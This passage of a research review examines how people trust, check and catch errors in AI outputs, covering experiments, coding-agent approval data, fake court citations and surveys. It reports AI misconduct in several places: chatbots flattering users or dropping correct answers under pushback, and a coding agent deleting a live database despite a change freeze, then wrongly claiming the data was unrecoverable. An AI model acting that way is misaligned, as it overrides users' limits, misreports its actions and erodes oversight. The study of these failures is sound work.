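Participants who received no feedback still resisted some of the false advice. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. How well participants told false arguments from true ones depended on how sure they were of their own answers. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that false arguments were about 17 percentage points less persuasive than true ones for someone who was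 90% sure, but only about one point less for someone who was 50% sure. People often consult an AI tool because they don't know the answer, and that is when they are worst at recognizing a wrong one.

Resisting a false argument did not make people more careful with the adviser later. By the last conversation, those who had heard only false arguments followed it as readily as those who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the experiment with photographs of faces described earlier, an apparent mistake that nobody confirmed also had little effect on how people treated the AI's next prediction. A user may therefore need to be confident that the tool was wrong before a failure changes how much she relies on it.

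Participants' opinions of the advisers were more accurate than their decisions about whether to follow them. In the second experiment, they correctly reported that the adviser with a perfect record had been wrong less often than the others, although they had followed all three equally. In the first, where they did get feedback, they rated the adviser that was never right at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still followed it on the last question. A survey alone would have made participants look more cautious than they were.

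Feedback doesn't always lead people to rely on a tool sensibly. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date. Participants then saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Those who learned what each couple had decided moved further towards the AI's predictions on average. But the share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it from 3% to 7%. Feedback improved participants' accuracy only slightly.

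People tended to go against the AI after they had followed it on a case and their own first guess turned out to be better. A single outcome, though, is poor evidence about a forecast. If an AI correctly gives couples a 70% chance of a second date, about three in ten will still say no, and each of those will look like a failure. Anyone who reads the contract can see that a notice period is wrong, but if the paralegal asks for advice on negotiating with a supplier and the talks go badly, she learns much less about the tool.

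### How many errors people catch

Other researchers have planted errors and asked people to look for them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one explanation in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error.

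| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.2 |

Some correct reports must have been luck, since 15.5% of people reported an error where there was none. If the same share of people would have reported an error whatever they read, only about 28% really detected the missing step, compared with 60% or more for the other two errors. These figures are probably higher than detection rates in ordinary use, where nobody asks the reader to look for a mistake.

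The missing steps also reduced trust in the model the least, as one would expect if people lose trust mainly over failures they notice. People who reported an error tended to trust the model less. Park and colleagues attribute this correlation partly to people examining an explanation less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The correlation would also appear if finding an error made people trust the model less, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

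Park and colleagues examined unaltered explanations from six models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw. Readers would therefore most often meet the error they were worst at catching. A contract summary that leaves out the indemnity clause has the same kind of flaw.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel*, named after an AI system that grades teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested 12 people with teaching experience. The experts first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had warned the experts, "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy".

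The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted as valid, and wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A four-point error on this scale gives the best possible score to something that deserved the worst, or the reverse. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the expert clearly disagreed with the score, so some of the errors counted as missed may have made an expert hesitate.

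The experts revised 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But an expert who rejects a planted error has no reason to change her own score, so the low rate of revision is not in itself a fault. Scoring the videos first probably protected the experts, because each already had an independent judgement to compare with the AI's.

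People can also miss errors because they don't know enough about the subject. One of the biology videos placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, although the AI detected the mistake. One expert commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

### Fluent and friendly answers

The Scientific American essay *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* argues that people take plausible language as a sign of truth, and calls this confusion "epistemia". Jones and colleagues tested something close to this in their third experiment, where half the students saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer instead of having a conversation. The message persuaded 17% of them to give up their correct answer, while a conversation persuaded 42%, so people were responding to much more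 than the fact that an AI had given an answer.

A conversation adds several things at once, including arguments, length and friendliness. Conversations in which the AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message had about two and a half times the odds of success, after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

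*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment that did vary conversational style. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The experiment also tested ways of prompting users to verify the answers, and only users who clicked to verify them became more sceptical.

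Friendliness may also make errors more frequent. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warmer versions made significantly more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). Training a chatbot to be more pleasant could therefore raise its error rate while making users less likely to notice the errors.

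A confident tone has a similar effect. Park and colleagues used phrases such as "without doubt" in some of their explanations and "might" or "perhaps" in others. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error than neutral wording did. For a reader with a 60% chance of reporting an error after neutral wording, the estimated effect would lower that chance to about 48%. Tone had no clear effect on how much people said they trusted the model, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change.

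A user who does suspect an error may ask the tool about it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a Harvard study of professionals at Boston Consulting Group who challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they pushed back, the more the AI tried to persuade them, including with flattery. In the climate study described earlier, models instead abandoned correct answers when users objected, so users can learn little from either response about whether the original answer was correct.

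### Wrong answers that make people more confident

People who know that they don't know an answer have a reason to look it up, and AI advice can remove that reason. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that few online texts mention and used a model that nearly always answered the questions incorrectly.

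In the one experiment that also measured confidence, participants without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions, answered 28% correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. Participants who could ask the AI declined only 1%, answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76.

Financial incentives helped a little. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people with access to the AI consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. They still declined only 2% of the questions. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries now do above search results, and the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

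Relying on the AI could have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been because the AI's advice was usually wrong. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions on which it would fail. Most AI tools answer most factual questions correctly, so someone with ordinary experience of them could reasonably have expected good advice. The near disappearance of "I don't know" is still worrying, because it was the one response that might have led people to look elsewhere on questions where they needed to.

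Other experiments suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether advice was right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.8 out of 7 after correct AI advice and 5.7 after incorrect advice. The difference is statistically significant but too small to alert anyone to an error. In an experiment from *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice ended the session more confident in the AI than when they began. Seeing the advice raised their confidence whether or not they relied on it.

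### When errors become rarer

As tools improve, their users have fewer errors to find, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 in visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked students to sort images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy, and told them what proportion was cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

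Part of this is a reasonable response to uncertainty. If only one cell in ten is cancerous, a slightly odd-looking cell is less likely to be cancerous, so a sensible observer wants stronger evidence before calling it that. Similarly, if a tool is hardly ever wrong, a paralegal who sees a slightly unusual notice period in a summary has good reason to assume that the contract itself is unusual. But she would be wrong not to check the contract if checking takes a minute and a mistake costs £20,000.

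Epping and colleagues found that the majority view of seven students missed an even larger share of the rare cancerous cells than a typical student did. A majority vote will usually miss what most individuals miss. A firm that wanted a second paralegal to catch rare errors would do better to investigate whenever either paralegal raised a doubt.

Feedback can affect how often people miss what they are looking for. In a field experiment on a platform that pays people to label medical images, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform also mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. When half of these feedback images were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the rest. This suggests that users might stay more alert if errors were more common in practice tasks than in their real work, but this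 needs testing with AI tools.

Researchers do not yet seem to have varied how often a generative tool makes errors and measured what share of them users catch. The closest evidence is an experiment in which operators of automated systems caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Spotting a cancerous cell in a picture differs from checking a summary of a contract, because the user can compare the summary with the contract.

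The table shows what would follow if the same thing happened with AI summaries. All the numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 summaries | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 50 | 5 |
| Share the user catches | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong summaries she catches | 40 | 1.5 |
| Wrong summaries she misses | 10 | 3.5 |

The newer tool makes a tenth as many errors, but the number the user misses falls only from 10 to 3.5. She is still better off with it, and would be even if she missed all 5 of its errors. However, she would greatly overestimate its reliability. She would catch about 27 times fewer errors than before, and if she assumed there were no others, she would think the newer tool failed about once in 670 summaries, when it really failed once in 200.

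## Usage records, field studies and reported incidents

Unlike most of the experiments described so far, usage logs and court decisions cover people who use AI tools for months in work that matters to them. But these records tend to leave out how often the tool worked, how many failures nobody noticed and how many people quietly stopped using it.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user can approve each action, or switch on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something goes wrong.

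Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, turn on full automatic approval and how often they interrupt the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working to when it stops) among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

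Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to a change in how users supervise the agent. In its account, new users vet each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when needed. The rise in automatic approval could also be a sign of complacency, but the rise in interruptions fits Anthropic's explanation better. However, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

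The averages could also rise without any user changing their behavior. Suppose half of new users always approve actions by hand, and the other half use automatic approval in 40% of their sessions. The average is 20% at first, but it rises to 40% if the first half give up the tool within a few months. The users with 750 sessions were also unusual. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends.

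Checking less can also be the right response to a better tool. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Sarkar (2025), which Anthropic cites, found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. They may be less careful, or better at judging code and choosing what to delegate.

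### What approval prompts catch

To tell complacency from good supervision, a researcher needs to know when the user should have stepped in. Anthropic provided some evidence on this in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where it argued for replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check. It reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, gives an earlier figure of 93%.

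Users may approve most requests because nearly all of them are safe, rather than because they are careless. They rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not approve everything automatically. However, a user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, without having found an error.

The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a person approve commands after the check would have added little protection.

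Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". The drop may partly reflect differences between people, because testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have reached the fiftieth sooner. The testers also had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may well be more careful on real projects. But real users see far more prompts. A later Anthropic report puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

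Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, about 48% of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written rules that in practice let it run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Since August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. Later records of automatic approval will be weaker evidence of trust because many users will not have chosen it.

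### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) followed what people did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One recalled that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

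The researchers then observed 36 people in a laboratory as each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a fault that the tests missed in the other two. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on, but were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

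Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 23 tasks the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero, but rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal it. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence of the fault, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant, much like the "looking-but-not-seeing" of the students in the spacecraft simulation.

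Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share of faults fixed. If that holds more widely, the experienced users in Anthropic's logs may have become more comfortable with the agent without getting better at catching its mistakes.

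After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they targeted their checks and interpreted the results better. Practice could explain some of this improvement, and at least one participant suspected a trap in the later tasks.

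A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the hidden fault came before or after the visible one. That comparison is also weak, because each person went through the same order twice and so had seen a visible failure by the second round.

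The early failure in the spacecraft experiment had a longer effect, perhaps because those students knew exactly which readings to open, whereas the programmers had to think of a test themselves.

There is less evidence from medicine. Axios describes a Yale study from May 2026 in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted, but the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. Writing their own notes first probably protected them, just as scoring the teaching videos first protected the experts in the grading experiment. A doctor who starts from the AI's draft would not have that protection.

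### Invented court citations

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly cited nonexistent cases in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such citations. It contained 116 decisions in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 712 in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

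The best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, made news around the world in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but two years later called that assumption naive. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the database's American entries involving lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

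Publicity may still have made many people more careful, because a lawyer who read about the case and now looks up every citation would not appear in the database. Most of those who do appear are not lawyers. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve people representing themselves. Such people also make up 64% of a separate British collection in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which includes suspected and disputed cases. Many of them may never have heard the warnings. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, analysed 114 cases and found that the great majority of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms, where there may be nobody else to check a brief.

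Lawyers who had heard of *Mata* may still have given more weight to their own good experience with AI tools, as the gap between description and experience would predict. The database is not enough to test this, because it does not record how many good citations each person had received before the bad one.

### Why the count does not measure vigilance

The number of recorded cases is roughly

F × a × h × u × r

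where F is the number of court filings, a is the share prepared with AI, h is the chance that the AI's draft contains an invented citation, u is the chance that nobody removes it before filing, and r is the chance that a court notices and writes about it. Only u depends on how carefully people check. The total can therefore rise while people check just as much as before, or even more.

Use of AI has grown. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a random sample of 1,600 American federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through a detector of AI-generated text. The detector flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It had wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI was widely used.

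Growth in use does not explain the whole rise, however. The share of complaints with AI text tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 3.5% to 10.5%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Over the same period, American entries in the database rose fourteenfold, from 37 to 524, by the count in Langham (2026). The comparison is rough because the tripling is based on about 7 flagged complaints in 2024 and 21 in 2025, and most invented citations probably appear in later documents.

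Better detection could explain much of the remaining increase. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, so he had to go back and find earlier cases. Judges and opposing lawyers have also since learned what to look for.

The people filing have also changed. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that AI helped to draft 13.9% of self-represented complaints that did not use a standard form. These complaints cited more sources and came disproportionately from people filing for the first time. First-time filers have not had a long run of good legal results from AI that could make them complacent, so an increase in first-time filers could raise the number of reported incidents even if nobody became less careful.

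Invented citations were not rare with some of the tools people used. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, more than some earlier models. Newer models also gave more citations per document. If GPT-5.1's errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one invented citation. Both rates are far higher than the paralegal's 1 bad summary in 200.

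The quarterly number of cases has fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, which would lower h, so neither this fall nor the earlier rise shows that people's carefulness has changed. The recent figures may still rise. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but lists only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions probably concern decisions from earlier quarters.

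Errors may also be shifting toward kinds that courts are less likely to notice. In one British entry in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited one invented case and misrepresented four real ones. Misrepresentations are harder to find because someone has to read the judgment, whereas a search for the case's name is enough to expose an invented one.

Scientific papers allow a better count of invented references, because a researcher can check every reference, not just those that somebody challenged. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. That is about 1 in 760 of all the references audited, and the rate for 2025 must be higher because some of those references came from other years. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented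 references. The audit cannot separate how often AI tools invented references from how often authors failed to remove them.

### What courts found about checking

Court decisions give details that a count leaves out. In *Mata*, the judge found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance". In *Farris*, a 2026 appeal described by Vaquill, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product sold to lawyers. The court warned that even tools from trusted legal suppliers can make errors.

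Some people encounter AI errors without deliberately consulting a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer produced during an internet search.

A second reader often misses fake citations too. Courts have begun to criticise lawyers for failing to spot them in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). Those lawyers had a strong incentive to find flaws in the other side's brief, but they may have assumed the citations were real, as most in formal documents still are.

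Even a public and embarrassing failure doesn't always lead people to check their citations. In an appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer found six invented cases in the opening brief. The reply brief admitted "a serious error" but cited more invented cases, and the papers contained 23 fake citations in all. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) reports a similar sequence, in which the lawyers' corrected brief contained new inventions. Such cases attract attention because they are extreme, so they don't show what most people do after being caught. Checking can be as simple as looking up a case name, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so.

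Penalties may give lawyers less reason to check citations than the headlines suggest. Among the American entries in which a lawyer had to pay something, the median sum was $3,000. Suppose a lawyer files a brief with ten unchecked citations from GPT-5.1, and that courts penalise one in twenty briefs that contain an invented case. Her expected penalty is about $75. Looking up the ten cases would take roughly 15 minutes, which also costs $75 at $300 an hour. The risk to her reputation may well make checking worthwhile. One federal court cited by Liu and colleagues noted the need for heavier penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

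### After an agent destroys data

A coding agent can do damage before its user has anything to check, whereas an invented citation does harm only once somebody relies on it. For its report on automatic approval, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged as suspicious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. The rates across all sessions must be far lower. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

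The best-known individual case happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about his progress. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. He then got messages from the agent that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

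Lemkin said publicly that the experience had made him worry about safety, but he kept building with Replit and later released several applications made with it. His stated trust fell while his reliance continued, as happened with participants in some of the experiments. He also had good reasons to continue, since he had recovered his data and Replit quickly announced that it would separate test databases from live ones, which made a repeat less likely.

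His case is well documented partly because he had a large audience and kept using the product. A user who loses a week's work to an agent and cancels her subscription may never say why. In the company's logs, her cancellation looks the same as that of a customer whose project has ended.

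## Surveys and interviews

In one study, about half the users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust. Larger surveys show that use of AI is rising quickly, while many people say they distrust it. People can use a tool without relying on it, which is part of why these results conflict less than they seem to.

### What people say hallucinations did to their trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports on an online survey of 192 people, conducted in December 2024 and January 2025 with mostly open-ended questions. Nearly all of them lived in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 who used AI chatbots, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

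Only 68% of these users said they had encountered a hallucination, while 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. Among those who had, the share whose trust was unchanged could be anywhere from 25% to 72%, depending on how the other 32% answered the question about trust.

Unchanged trust can also be either low or high. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning" and so had little trust to lose. Another still put their trust at 90% to 95% because they usually got very good answers.

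Some of the reported losses of trust came from the questionnaire itself, which included an example of a hallucination. At least two participants had not known about hallucinations and seem to have lost trust when they saw the example, rather than after discovering a failure in their own work. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it.

The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and about a quarter of the participants were students. The researchers argue that the sample is large and varied enough to represent people from similar cultural backgrounds. That claim seems too strong, because people who volunteer to answer up to 15 questions about ChatGPT have probably thought about it more than most users.

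### Trust that depends on the stakes

About one in nine participants described adjusting their trust to the situation. One said they trusted the information 100% "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. This participant was probably describing reliance rather than trust, because an answer is no more likely to be right when less depends on it.

Another participant was more likely to check an answer when an error would matter more, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when the answer looked illogical. Checking more when one knows less is sensible, but other participants checked less. Of the few who explained why they never checked, most seemed to lack the knowledge to question the answers. One had thought ChatGPT was "reputable".

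Among participants who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, but looking for illogical answers helps only with errors that look wrong.

The researchers conclude that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust, not to distrust AI in general. Participants expressed little general distrust in their answers. A few went back to ordinary web searches, but others became more suspicious without using ChatGPT any less. It is unclear whether their trust was calibrated, because the researchers did not measure how reliable ChatGPT was on the participants' own tasks.

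### Trends among software developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. The table combines results from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The 2026 usage figure comes from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

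| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Have a favourable view of using them | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | 43% | 33% | question changed |
| Distrust their accuracy | 30% | 46% | question changed |

ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes the 2025 results as a sign that developers' confidence was slipping. However, much of the apparent fall in trust could come from a change in who answered the trust question. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents used AI tools and 37,302 answered that question, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only users. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, almost as many as the 33,662 who answered the question about use, 21.5% of whom were not using AI tools.

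If none of those non-users trusted the tools, trust among users was about 42% in 2025, almost the same as the year before. If one in ten did, it was 39%. If all the non-users distrusted the tools, distrust among users was 31%, compared with 30% in 2024. The fall in favourable views may also reflect a difference in who was counted, because the 2024 figure seems to leave out people who had no plans to use AI.

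The mix of users also changed, and developers who started using AI between 2024 and 2025 were probably more doubtful about it than earlier adopters. If only a quarter of these newcomers trusted the tools and everyone else felt as before, the share of users who trusted them would have fallen from 43% to 39%. The published fall could therefore have happened without any developer losing trust after a failure.

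Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of developers had some trust in AI output in 2026, "a huge increase" from the year before. Most of that increase probably comes from new wording in the survey. The largest group, 48%, chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A developer who checks everything because she distrusts the tool could choose that answer and be counted as trusting it. 16% trusted AI for many tasks but not for important work decisions, 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

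The sample is another reason for caution. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey through Stack Overflow. The number of responses fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 30,903 in 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of people now visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who ask an AI tool instead are less likely to see the survey, so it may understate both use and trust.

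Reported frustrations are even harder to compare over time because the survey questions differed. In 2024, Stack Overflow asked what made AI difficult for respondents' teams, and 66% said they didn't trust its output. In 2025, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (Antipov, 2026) reports that nearly 59% of respondents in 2026 gave a reason for deliberately avoiding AI at work or in their studies. The most common reason, at 17%, was fear of losing skills or training their own replacement, rather than concern about errors.

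### The general public

Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report that 49% of American adults had used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The figures come from a February 2026 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew also reports that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily and that 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work.

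Pew also describes Americans as "deeply skeptical" of AI, because more of them expected it to harm them and society than to benefit them. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to expect harm. But these questions are about AI's effects, not the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and someone who expects AI to harm society may still trust what it says about a recipe.

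Failures also don't seem to be the main reason people stay away from chatbots. *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026) describes a later Pew analysis in which the most common major reason was lack of interest, given by 60% of non-users. Non-users who worried about accuracy may have learned about errors from the news, since many of them have presumably never used a chatbot.

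### Why people use tools they say they distrust

A developer can sensibly use a tool that she expects to be wrong one time in five if she can test its suggestions quickly. Usage surveys count her as a user even if she discards most of the suggestions. Use can therefore rise while trust is low without users being complacent. They would be complacent if they acted on outputs they distrusted without checking them.

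Many developers say they check AI answers. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller survey about learning, in which only 1% of respondents used AI alone and 58% combined it with technical documentation. In the main 2026 survey, 93% considered it at least somewhat important for an AI tool to cite its sources. Developers who want sources may not open them, though. Stack Overflow found that only 16% were visiting its site more often to check the source of AI answers, fewer than the year before.

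*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a 2025 global study by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, and the University of Melbourne. In it, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work because they had relied on it too much. The paper's own participants seem far more careful, since only 11% said they never checked. The two results are compatible if many employees check some outputs and not others. For example, a paralegal who reads every merger agreement but forwards AI summaries of routine letters unchecked could be among the 66% without being someone who never checks.

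People also seem to choose tasks where errors do little harm or are easy to find. In 2026, 67% of developers who used AI had it generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. In 2025, 76% of the developers who ruled out AI for some part of their work ruled it out for deployment and monitoring. These two factors are hard to separate here, because a mistake in familiar code is both easier to notice and less harmful than one that brings down a live service.

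Evidence for this explanation among the public is mixed. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that only 8% of adults had used chatbots to get election information. That may reflect caution, but many people may not have been looking for this information at all. Some people do use chatbots for higher-stakes questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who used them for health found the information helpful, though information that seems helpful can still be wrong, and a patient may not find out.

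Pressure at work probably explains some use. TechSpot's *Developers increasingly embrace AI tools* reports that some managers push their teams to adopt AI. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of AI agents rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, and attributes part of the spread to support from executives. Yet students, who have no employer telling them to use agents, were almost as likely to use them daily as developers were (38% and 40%). The share was 50% among senior executives, who are more likely to apply the pressure than to feel it. Some employers also discourage use. In the 2025 survey, 28% of respondents agreed that their company had strict rules against AI agents.

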